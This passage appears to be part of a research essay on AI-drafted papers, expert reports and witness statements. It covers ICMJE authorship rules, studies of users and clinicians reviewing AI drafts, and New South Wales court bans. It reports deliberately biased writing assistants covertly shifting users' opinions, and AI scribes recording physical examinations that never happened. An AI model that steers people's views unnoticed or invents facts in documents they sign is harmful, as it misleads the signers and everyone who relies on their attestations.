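Another approach is to replace authors with contributors, as Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed in 1997. *Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms* describes a contributor under this plan as anyone who did a substantial part of the work and took responsibility for that part, even if they did not write or revise the manuscript. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who had organised and overseen the work and double-checked its integrity.

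Journals still name authors, but many now also list contributions, which ICMJE strongly encourages. These lists usually use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which dates from 2015. A group derived its 14 roles from the free-form statements and acknowledgments in published research, according to *Transparency in authors’ contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication*. The sample statements in *CRediT for authors of articles* include two roles for the text itself, "writing—original draft" and "writing—review and editing".

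CRediT describes contributions and does not determine who counts as an author. Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, want journals to use it but not to abolish authorship, because hiring and promotion committees have no reliable way to reward someone who is only a contributor. They would keep a role like the guarantor's, with at least one team member responsible for the quality and integrity of the whole paper.

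A contribution list might have exposed some guest authors, since an academic who had only skimmed a draft would have had to claim a role or leave the line blank. It would have been less useful against Wyeth because, as *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing* points out, CRediT has no role for instigating a paper, owning the data or marketing the product. AI drafting creates a different problem, because it is hard to see which team member could claim "original draft" if a model wrote the first version. The team can leave the role empty and explain why in the acknowledgments, or the person who typed the prompt can claim it and mislead readers.

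### What authors must disclose about AI

ICMJE's May 2023 update introduced a section on AI-assisted work, and ICMJE (2024) lists further guidance on how to acknowledge such work. In January 2026 the committee added Section V on AI, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. Some of it repeats earlier passages because, according to a note in the annotated version, ICMJE (2026), some readers look up only the section they need.

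Journals should require authors to disclose, when they submit a paper, whether they used AI-assisted technologies to produce it. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells authors who used AI to describe how in the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgments, and the use of AI to collect or analyse data or generate figures belongs in the methods. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that users should name the tool and say what they used it for.

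Authors should also review and edit what the AI produced, attribute all quoted material with full citations, and never cite AI output as a primary source. If they do not disclose their use of AI, a journal may have to take corrective action and, in some circumstances, may treat the omission as misconduct.

The only thing ICMJE's AI guidance says authors "should be able to assert" is that their paper contains no plagiarism, including in AI-generated text and images. English experts must declare that the opinions in a report are their own, but ICMJE does not ask authors to declare that a paper's interpretation is theirs or that they can explain it. An author who barely understands a paper's discussion section could therefore still truthfully assert that it contains no plagiarism.

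The instruction to "review and edit" is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 change to the drafting criterion. An author may approve a colleague's draft without changing it, but is apparently supposed to edit one written by AI. The committee probably only wants authors to correct errors, in which case a draft without errors would need no editing.

ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* only briefly addresses whether AI may write a paper. Using AI to check spelling and grammar is generally acceptable, but using it to generate content "must be considered in the context of the work". The committee does not explain which contexts would make this unacceptable, so each journal has to decide.

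### Why a chatbot cannot be an author

The usual argument against listing a chatbot as an author has three premises:

1. An author must be accountable for the work.
2. Only someone who can bear responsibility can be accountable.
3. A chatbot cannot bear responsibility.

Journals deny authorship to chatbots mainly because a chatbot cannot be held accountable for the text. When Kiermer and colleagues surveyed a selection of journals in 2025, all those with a policy on the matter gave this reason. *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*, from the World Association of Medical Editors, also holds that most legal systems require an author to be a legal person and that a chatbot cannot give final approval. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) cites philosophers who think authorship requires intention and understanding.

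The claim that a chatbot cannot bear responsibility holds up fairly well. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can ask the agent about its actions, discuss the answers and impose a sanction. A chatbot will answer an editor's questions about a paragraph, but neither a journal nor a court can punish it. *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2024) likewise grants that AI may be able to explain how an article came about, but maintains that only persons can be morally responsible.

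A human might be able to take responsibility for what an AI system publishes. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) describes Project Rachel, in which an AI identity published more than a dozen papers, collected citations and received an invitation to review for a journal. Vidal and Monperrus, who were both among the project's researchers, propose giving every such system a permanent public identifier linked to the verified identifier of at least one human operator. Readers could then find out who is responsible if a paper turns out to contain fabricated data. The proposal supports the premise that accountability requires a person, because the operator would have to answer for a paper published under the AI system's name.

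The premise that every author must be accountable is harder to defend. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that many human authors would not meet this requirement. A data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis under study, and a large medical collaboration may have nobody who can vouch for every part. Levy also rejects a weaker requirement, that an author only be able to set up procedures for checking the work, because a research coordinator who took no part in the study could meet it.

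Levy's case against the weaker reading is unconvincing, because authors must also have contributed substantially to the research and the coordinator has not. The 2013 editorial in any case describes a more demanding kind of accountability, which includes knowing who did what and having confidence in them. This depends on other people. The clinician can answer for the statistics by trusting the statistician, whom an editor can question. If a model did the statistics, the clinician has no such colleague, and somebody on the team has to check the model's work.

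Levy sees three options. Journals could drop accountability, in which case they may have to admit that AI systems already qualify as authors. They could enforce it strictly and give most contributors a lesser title. Or they could make each author accountable only for his or her own contribution. He says the last option would change current practice least and would still exclude AI. Kiermer and colleagues, who include editors from *JAMA*, *Nature* and PLOS, recommend something close to it, but add that at least one person must take responsibility for the whole. The premise that authors must be accountable still holds if it applies to each author's own contribution.

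Kaebnick and colleagues admit that their argument may look like "sheer stipulation", since it would reserve authorship for people even if AI wrote equally good papers. They reply that their journals exist partly to maintain a community of people who think responsibly about ethics in health care and biology, not merely to produce publishable papers. Teixeira da Silva (2024) suspects that fear of being outperformed is behind the exclusion. That may be true of some editors, but it would not make a chatbot any more answerable. Readers use a byline to find out whom to ask when something looks wrong, so it is reasonable to leave off any name that cannot serve that purpose.

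### A trial report written from its tables

This does not settle which humans may sign an AI-written paper. Suppose four researchers finish a trial of a blood-pressure drug in older people. One of them gives the tables of results to an AI model, which writes a full manuscript. The discussion section attributes some extra falls among patients on the drug to chance. The team corrects a dose, softens two adjectives, and signs the paper.

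All four meet the contribution criterion, because they designed the trial, gathered the data or analysed the results. The model did much of the interpreting, but interpretation is only one of several ways to meet the criterion, and no named author needs to have done it.

This gap rarely matters with a human writer. A writer who decides that the falls were due to chance has helped interpret the data as well as draft the paper. If that contribution is substantial, the team must give the writer the chance to approve the final version, and a writer who approves it and accepts accountability becomes an author. A model can make the same decision but cannot be listed as an author, so the paper may contain an interpretation that none of its authors made.

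Nobody on the team drafted the paper, so each of the four must have reviewed it critically to qualify as an author. The person who typed the prompt cannot do this for the other three. Whether they have done it is the most uncertain part of the case. Light editing does not count against them, since an author may agree with a draft as it stands, but it does not prove much either. A team that tested every claim in the discussion against the data could correct the same dose and the same two adjectives as a team that skimmed for typing errors. Skimming surely falls short, but ICMJE does not define "critically" or specify how much more an author must do.

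The approval criterion is easy to meet, as all four have agreed to the final version.

They have also agreed to be accountable, and they can be accountable for the numbers. Under a section on data access that the committee added in January 2026, all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and editors may ask which authors had access and took part in the analysis. If a reader doubts a figure, the team can check it against the data.

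The team would find it harder to answer a reader who asks why they attributed the falls to chance. The researchers can study the question now and correct the paper if necessary, which is arguably all the accountability criterion requires. But ICMJE also expects an author to be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for specific parts. The four may be unable to do this honestly for the discussion, and they have no one else to refer the reader to.

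It is also unclear where the team should disclose the model's role. ICMJE puts writing assistance in the acknowledgments and data analysis in the methods, but it does not specify where to disclose that a model explained a safety result while writing it up. If the team reports only "writing assistance", readers will not learn that the model was the first to attribute the falls to chance.

If the team disclosed nothing, the model would only partly resemble a ghostwriter, the comparison raised in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026). Kiermer and colleagues object to ghost authors because hiding them prevents anyone from holding them accountable or discovering their conflicts of interest, but naming the model would not make it accountable. Guest authorship is a more useful comparison, because the doubt is whether the four people on the byline did enough to be listed as authors.

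### Can anyone answer for reasoning they never did?

On one view, the four researchers are authors because they stand behind the paper, regardless of how its sentences were written. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) treats authorship as a position of responsibility, in which the author can defend the work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and bear the consequences. Someone can do these things without having written the text, and medical journals have long accepted such people as senior authors.

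Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, replies that final approval is not enough. He argues that responsibility for a scientific claim exists in name only unless a contributor can understand, justify and defend it. He calls this capacity "authorial warrant" and requires it for each claim separately, taking up Levy's idea of local responsibility.

Mirończuk also separates routine from cognitive delegation. Formatting and language editing are routine. Delegation becomes cognitive when a model's output is the basis for deciding what the paper claims or how it supports the claim. A researcher who asks a model for possible references and then assesses each one has delegated a routine task, as long as she doesn't assume the list is complete. If she relies on the model's output to decide which sources are credible, she has delegated some of her judgment. The trial team did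 the same with the falls. Mirończuk would allow this if the researchers evaluated the result properly, even if they could not have produced it from scratch.

So people can answer for reasoning that came from elsewhere if they work through it themselves. Like the valve engineer who goes back to the stem, the trial team could look at how many falls there were, when they happened and at what dose, and conclude for themselves that chance is the best explanation. The objection that nobody can answer for reasoning they never did applies to a team that never does this.

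That repair does not work for past decisions. If the model made up a reason why the team chose the dose, the researchers have to remember the real reason and correct the sentence.

AI drafting can also separate credit from accountability, which Kiermer and colleagues call inseparable. According to *What Makes Creation Human?*, people who use AI take full responsibility for the output while others attribute part of the merit to the system. This is unfair to a researcher who did all the science and delegated only the prose, but less unfair to the trial team, which also delegated some of the thinking.

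The two views are closer than they first appear, since a person who cannot explain a claim is likely to struggle to defend it. A sensible standard for an AI-drafted paper would require at least one named author to be able to give the reasons for each claim. Many journals' written rules already demand more than this, since the standard would not require a clinician to be an expert in statistics. But it would stop four people from each approving a discussion that none of them could defend, which the ICMJE criteria do not prevent.

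Such a standard would be hard to enforce. ICMJE lets authors decide who qualifies as an author and refers disputes to their institution, not the editor. If all four researchers believe they reviewed the draft critically, there is no dispute. An editor can still ask the corresponding author about the falls. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that *JAMA* no longer allows AI-assisted replies to editors, but an author who cannot explain the discussion could still paste the editor's question into the model that wrote it.

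## Does AI drafting change what the signer knows and believes?

Courts and journals let people sign text they did not write if they review and adopt it. This assumes that a reviewer ends up with much the same knowledge and opinions as someone who wrote the text. Since 2023, researchers have tested parts of that assumption, mostly on volunteers writing short essays and doctors signing AI-drafted notes. Volunteers tend to approve drafts with few changes, and a slanted assistant shifts their opinions in the direction of its slant. Doctors check more carefully but still miss many planted errors. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on expert witnesses, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

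### Opinions that move towards the draft

In an early experiment (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, a forerunner of today's chatbots. The researchers had set up the model to favor one side and did not tell the participants.

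People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

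Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that tended to favor the same side as the model's suggestions. Only 10% of people whose assistant's suggestions matched their views, and 30% of those whose assistant's suggestions opposed them, thought the suggestions were unbalanced.

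Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only after the writing task, which was the main weakness of their study. Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, including Jakesch, fixed this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments. In one, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a biased GPT-4 assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's did not.

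The other experiment, on standardised tests, involved 1,485 people and found a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, and it was larger than the shift among people who read the same arguments as a list. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers measured only short-term effects and could not say what caused them.

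One possible cause is that writers start judging the model's suggestions before they have worked out their own ideas. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions and asked what they had been thinking, then analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. They found that writers often worked in this order and then built on the suggestions. A topic was more likely to appear in an essay if a suggestion had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

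All these assistants were deliberately slanted. An ordinary chatbot has no programmed view about valves, but a signer can supply the slant. 3M's expert in the Watson Grinding case created much the same kind of biased assistant when he asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was not at fault. An expert who does this may start out merely willing to help the client and end up sincerely persuaded. He could then truthfully declare that the opinion is his own, but he would still be making a false claim about his method if he signed a report stating that he reached the opinion by examining the evidence.

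### Text that overstates the signer's view

An assistant without a deliberate slant also changes how an opinion reads. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals. Each participant gave a rating from 0 to 100, listed reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then drafted a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph, and the participant could edit the draft until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones a model had drafted.

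The writers edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time, usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. But readers rated the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. The gain in confidence was 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had sounded among the least confident. An expert with weak evidence should also sound unconfident, so a fluent AI draft is most likely to mislead when her evidence is weakest.

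The amount of distortion depended on what the model had to work with:

| What the writer gave the model | Nearest level of drafting help | Average distortion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A rating only | 4: supplying reasons | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 3: drafting from notes | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph, to "improve" | 2: rewording | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 2: rewording | 4.8 |

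Rewording therefore did about half as much damage as drafting, which is still a lot for something many people regard as harmless. Drafting from bullet points was almost as bad as drafting from a bare number. This counts against the view that an expert is safe as long as the model works from her notes, though two or three bullet points about immigration give a model much less detail than forty lines about a broken valve.

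Most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views look more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so did not make them edit more. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably help either.

A more favorable interpretation of these results is that some people write badly, and a model may express their real opinion better than they can, as many of the writers believed. The writers also had nothing at stake, while an expert who expects cross-examination will presumably read more carefully. But an expert can't assume that a sentence matches her view just because she likes it, since people in this experiment liked sentences that overstated what they had written themselves.

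### Feeling like the author, and remembering the text

Agreeing with a text is different from feeling that one wrote it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with 30 and 96 participants in which GPT-3 wrote postcards for them. Participants did not consider themselves the owners of the text, but they also did not name the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the wording. The mismatch between whom they considered the owner and whom they named as the author was even larger when they believed a person had ghostwritten the card, so leaving out a ghostwriter's name is not specific to AI.

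Writing a postcard does not involve attesting to anything, and these experiments predate journal rules on crediting AI. How an expert feels about the prose also matters little to a court, which asks whether the opinion is hers. It matters more whether she knows what the report says and why.

The best-known evidence on that point is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays in three groups of 18, one using ChatGPT, one a search engine and one no tool. The ChatGPT group was the worst at quoting from the essays they had just produced and felt the least ownership of them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched from ChatGPT to no tool or the reverse. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises the result using the researchers' own phrase, "cognitive debt", and reports that the effects lingered when ChatGPT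 users later wrote unaided.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object to much of this in *Comment on*, a detailed critique of the study. They calculate that the design needed about 159 people. They found that the study reports the fourth session's quoting results in opposite directions in its results and discussion sections. They also doubt that quoting one sentence shows much about learning. The original researchers had asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

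These criticisms are fair, but the study still supports the modest finding that people remember sentences less well if they did not compose them. The search-engine group quoted about as well as the group with no tool, which suggests that people remember the words they compose even when some of the facts come from elsewhere. But with only 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. An expert can also reread her report the night before she testifies, but if she never knew why a paragraph was there, rereading will remind her only of what it says.

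The valve operator faces a different danger, because a draft might change the memory she is supposed to report. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that chatbots amplified false memories in the witnesses they interviewed. A misleading interview question can plant a detail, but a model that only writes up the operator's notes asks her nothing, so the finding doesn't transfer directly. Still, if the draft says an alarm was sounding and she approves it, she has read about the alarm in what looks like her own account, and she may later find it hard to tell whether she remembers hearing it or only reading about it.

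### How well do professionals check drafts?

The best recent evidence on professionals comes from doctors, many of whom now use AI scribes. These programs listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor reviews and signs. The doctor was present for the consultation, like the operator on shift, and can compare the draft with what happened.

Doctors edit more than the volunteers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment did. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The software's vendor supplied these figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes. The percentages don't show whether doctors left a note unedited because it was perfect or because they hadn't read it.

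*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* is more reassuring about what doctors look for when they edit AI drafts. Eight coders examined notes from 200 consultations and found that most edits concerned clinical facts, such as tests ordered, symptoms and prescriptions, while edits to style were much rarer. Some doctors also changed how certain a diagnosis sounded, a kind of correction the political writers seldom made.

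In 2025, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted notes to measure how many reviewers miss. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). *For the record*, a review article on AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports an older result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may have done better there partly because software that mishears a word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, while a language model's mistakes usually read well.

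Experience only partly protects experts from a wrong conclusion supplied by a model. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 40 sets of mammograms with an AI's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Bad advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label, so a wrong draft from a respected colleague might mislead an expert as badly as one from an AI.

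Careful checking also removes much of the reason for using AI. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors to test AI-drafted replies. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing the drafts than they would spend writing. Someone who adopted the tool to save time will be tempted to edit less.

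### Why reviewing differs from composing

When the valve engineer writes her own report, she has to decide what to say in each sentence. To describe how she examined the stem, she has to recall which instrument she used. When she reviews a draft, she only has to decide whether each sentence is acceptable, and she can find many sentences acceptable that she would never have written. Fluent prose makes them easier to accept because there is no awkward wording to help her notice that something is missing, as Hancock found in *Kohls v. Ellison* when GPT-4o filled in his placeholders.

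A draft can also fill gaps with things that nobody did. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial AI scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of simulated telephone consultations, presenting what the patient said as the doctor's findings. No doctor had yet reviewed the notes, but a doctor who signed one with this error would have falsely attested to how the findings were obtained, in a sentence that looks routine.

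Missing material is harder to find in principle, since nothing in the draft points to it. If the engineer's notes mention scratches that might support the manufacturer's theory of overtightening, and the draft leaves them out, every sentence in the draft could still be true. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal drafting, argues that a reviewer can find such an omission only by redoing the work.

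That is right about a signer who never did the work, but too pessimistic about one who did. The engineer who examined the stem can check the draft against her notes. If she uploaded photographs and let the model do the analysis, she has nothing to check it against.

People seem to be mediocre at finding both omissions and other errors, and the evidence that they are worse at finding omissions is weak. *For the record* says that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, but the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught them about as often as other errors. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians independently highlighted 52.2% of the omissions that a checking tool had flagged. They were co-authors doing a review task, so ordinary users would probably find fewer.

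AI reviewers detect added or altered facts much better than omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI reviewers pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single error, and measured how often the faulty note scored lower, which would be 0.5 by chance. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission. If an expert asks a second model whether her report is complete, a yes is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

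### The arithmetic of checking

Small error rates add up over a long document. Suppose a draft contains *n* statements, each of which is wrong with probability *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors. The chance that a given statement is wrong and stays wrong is *e*(1 − *d*). The chance that at least one error survives in the whole document is then

1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^*n*

For a short report with 40 statements, this gives:

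| Share of errors caught | 2% of statements wrong | 0.2% of statements wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8% |
| One in three | 42% | 5% |
| Half | 33% | 4% |
| Nine in ten | 8% | 1% |

These inputs are illustrative, but the 2% is plausible. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences and found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. If the formula uses 1.47% and the catch rates of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, about a third of 40-statement documents would keep at least one false statement. The risk also rises sharply with length. If 2% of statements are wrong and the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, a report with 400 statements has a 55% chance of keeping at least one.

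The formula assumes that errors occur independently and that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each one, but neither is quite true. If a model misidentifies which end of the stem broke, it may get six sentences wrong at once, and a tired reviewer may miss all six. For the same average error rate, this clustering means fewer reports contain errors, but the faulty ones have more errors on average. The formula also gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong cause of failure, and it doesn't count omissions, because they are not statements in the draft.

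### What if drafts become nearly error-free?

Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with hard factual questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

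Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on the test, at 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It therefore guessed on more than half of the 21% that it could not answer. This rate excludes the questions it answered correctly, so it does not mean that half of what the model writes is false. But a model can evidently answer most questions correctly and still guess at many of the others.

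Developers also publish their own figures, which can change quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's September launch post for its Astra model gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same afternoon. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate.

Drafting a report from notes differs from answering a quiz, but a model's tendency to guess still matters wherever the notes omit a detail. If they don't name the instrument the engineer used, a model that guesses would write "electron microscope" where a cautious one would leave a gap or prompt the engineer for it.

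If models improve until only 0.2% of statements are wrong, the formula gives an unchecked draft of 40 statements an 8% risk of containing at least one error. This is the same risk as for a draft with a 2% error rate whose reviewer catches nine errors in ten. But better drafts may also make reviewers careless. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and that reviewer stops checking, the risk rises from 8% to 18%. Nobody has measured how quickly experts relax their checking as drafts improve, so this example shows only what could happen.

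Greater accuracy would largely prevent false citations and wrong figures, but it would do less to prevent errors in statements about the signer. A model's training data can include everything published about metal fatigue without including whether this engineer looked at this stem, or how sure she was afterwards. Only she can supply those facts or notice if the draft gets them wrong.

If the model is very reliable, she might also be right to change her mind because of its draft, and she can make its argument her own by testing it against the stem. But a judge who hears an expert from each side expects them to have formed their opinions separately. If both experts start from drafts by the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even if neither report contains a mistake.

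## Do bans on AI drafting work?

A ban on AI drafting gives signers a clear rule, but there is little evidence of how many obey it. Perhaps the strictest court rule is in New South Wales, Australia. Since February 2025, its Supreme Court has forbidden witnesses of fact to use generative AI to write their statements and required experts to get the court's permission to use it in a report. In research, the journal *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023 and lifted the ban ten months later. In 2026, a machine-learning conference hid a trap in the papers under review and caught hundreds of peer reviewers breaking a ban.

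### The New South Wales rule

Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 in November 2024 and amended it in January 2025, days before it took effect. As amended, the Supreme Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) exempts tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe, translate or format (clause 6). It also exempts dedicated legal research software, and search engines that return only a list of websites. Lawyers may use generative AI for chronologies, summaries and legal arguments, as long as they don't rely solely on another AI tool to check citations.

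The rules for evidence are much stricter. Clause 10 bars generative AI from the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, which under clause 11 should reflect "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content". Clause 12 forbids using it for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" what a witness has written. The operator in the valve case can therefore dictate her account to transcription software, but she can't ask a chatbot to tidy up the transcript. Of the five levels of drafting help, only the first is open to her, and the note gives her no way to ask for an exception. (In exceptional cases the court may allow AI for an attachment, such as a chart.)

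Clause 13 requires a negative declaration, a signed statement that nobody used AI to produce the document's content. When a lawyer writes the draft, as often happens, the operator does not know what software the lawyer used. She may then be declaring something she has no personal knowledge of, in a document meant to record what she knows.

Clause 10 does allow AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. The court added this sentence in January 2025. The Supreme Court of NSW's *AI Practice Note* (2025) calls it a clarification but doesn't define "preparatory". A lawyer could presumably have a model sort the plant's logs into a timeline before interviewing the operator. It is less clear whether the lawyer could ask a model which topics to cover. Bhat and colleagues found that AI suggestions can steer what people write about, so a list of topics could shape the operator's statement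 even if AI wrote none of it, and her declaration would still be true.

The valve engineer, as an expert, can ask for permission, which lawyers call leave. Her application must identify:

- what she proposes to use the AI for
- the program and version, and its privacy or confidentiality settings
- the benefit she expects
- any documents she plans to give the program.

If the court agrees, the expert must state which parts of the report AI helped prepare. She must also attach a record of how she used it, including any prompts, unless the court excuses her. The note's examples of suitable uses are analysing sound or video, searching very large data sets and running statistics, none of which involves writing prose.

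The duty to attach prompts would have mattered in the Watson Grinding case, where the expert's logs came out only because a lawyer became suspicious. But an expert who intends to ask a chatbot to show that his client is "0% at fault" is unlikely to ask the court for permission first.

### The Chief Justice's reasons

*Change at the Bar and the Great Challenge of Gen AI* (Bell, 2025), a speech to barristers, lists six concerns: hallucinations, poor or outdated data, bias, the reuse of one person's prompts in answers to others, loss of confidentiality, and breach of copyright.

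These are reasons to be careful with any AI tool, but they do not explain why the note treats witnesses more strictly than lawyers. A hallucinated citation does most harm in a legal argument, where the note allows AI, and the operator's statement would cite nothing. The stricter rule depends on the statement being the witness's own. Bell thought it "wholly uncontroversial" that a statement should contain the witness's own knowledge, and that nobody should use AI to distort that knowledge. This reason is better than the other six because it would still apply to a model that never made mistakes.

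Bell's main reason in the case of experts was that an expert has to set out the steps of her reasoning so that the court can test them and the other side can question her fairly. He objected to experts who offer a bare assertion, particularly if AI produced it and they can't explain how it was reached. In a later speech, *Fabrication and Delegation*, Bell (2025) added that justice relies heavily on judges and lawyers taking personal responsibility for their work.

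*'Not a substitute'* (Neilson, 2024) reports that lawyers at a briefing in December 2024 objected most to a ban on putting confidential court material into any AI system, including closed systems that firms had built for themselves. Bell replied that he was "open to persuasion" if such systems could keep each case's data separate. The January amendment allowed this on conditions, which *AI ban in NSW courtrooms bends to pressure* (Neilson, 2025) presents as a partial answer to the critics. But the amendment dealt with confidentiality and left the rules on witnesses' words almost unchanged.

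Alvarez & Marsal's *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports* argues against the leave requirement. The firm supplies expert witnesses, so it has a commercial interest. It compared guidance from seven jurisdictions and found that only New South Wales required experts to seek leave first. It would instead let experts certify that they had kept the data confidential, that they had checked all AI-generated content, and that their opinions were independent and free of AI bias. An expert could honestly certify the first two, but people often fail to notice an assistant's slant, so certifying that an opinion is free of AI bias gives little assurance.

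### After the rule took effect

Bell told the barristers, after asking his judges, that nobody had applied for leave to use AI in an expert report in the first seven months. No published decision appears to have granted leave since. Experts may have stopped using AI, decided that permission was not worth the trouble, or used it without asking. Alvarez & Marsal suggest that experts might not ask because discussing a planned use of AI in court could reveal the client's strategy to the other side. The lack of applications is good evidence that the leave procedure isn't working as a route to supervised use, though one can infer almost nothing from it about how many reports contain AI drafting.

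Figures on hallucinated citations don't show whether bans work either. Bell's speech cites two dozen Australian decisions involving such citations, only two of them from New South Wales courts. That is weak evidence for the practice note's effect, because several of the decisions predate it and false citations turn up mainly in legal arguments, where the note permits AI.

Other courts in the state have nevertheless followed the Supreme Court. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six courts and tribunals that have adopted the note. Two of them, the District Court of NSW in its *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) and the Local Court of NSW in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also adopted any future amendments in advance. The note has had less influence outside the state. The Supreme Court of Victoria, for instance,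 lets people prepare court documents with AI if they verify them with "meaningful human control".

In November 2025, Bell invited lawyers to comment on the note's first year (*Use of Generative AI*, 2025). He told a dinner the following February that he expected the note to stay "broadly unchanged" and that an update was likely in March (*The year that was*, 2026). On 9 June, the note was still marked as under review on the UNSW list. The New South Wales rules for witnesses and experts were unchanged in September, when Williams, Roe and colleagues compared Australian courts' rules (*Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?*, 2026).

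### Bans in research

In January 2023, *Science*'s editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced in an editorial that the journal was banning text, figures and images produced by AI. It would treat a breach as scientific misconduct, like plagiarism or a doctored image. Thorp reasoned that authors already certified their work as original, and that text from ChatGPT was not original. In November 2023 the journal began to allow AI help with writing if authors disclosed it and the prompts they had used. ICMJE had been asking for disclosure since May.

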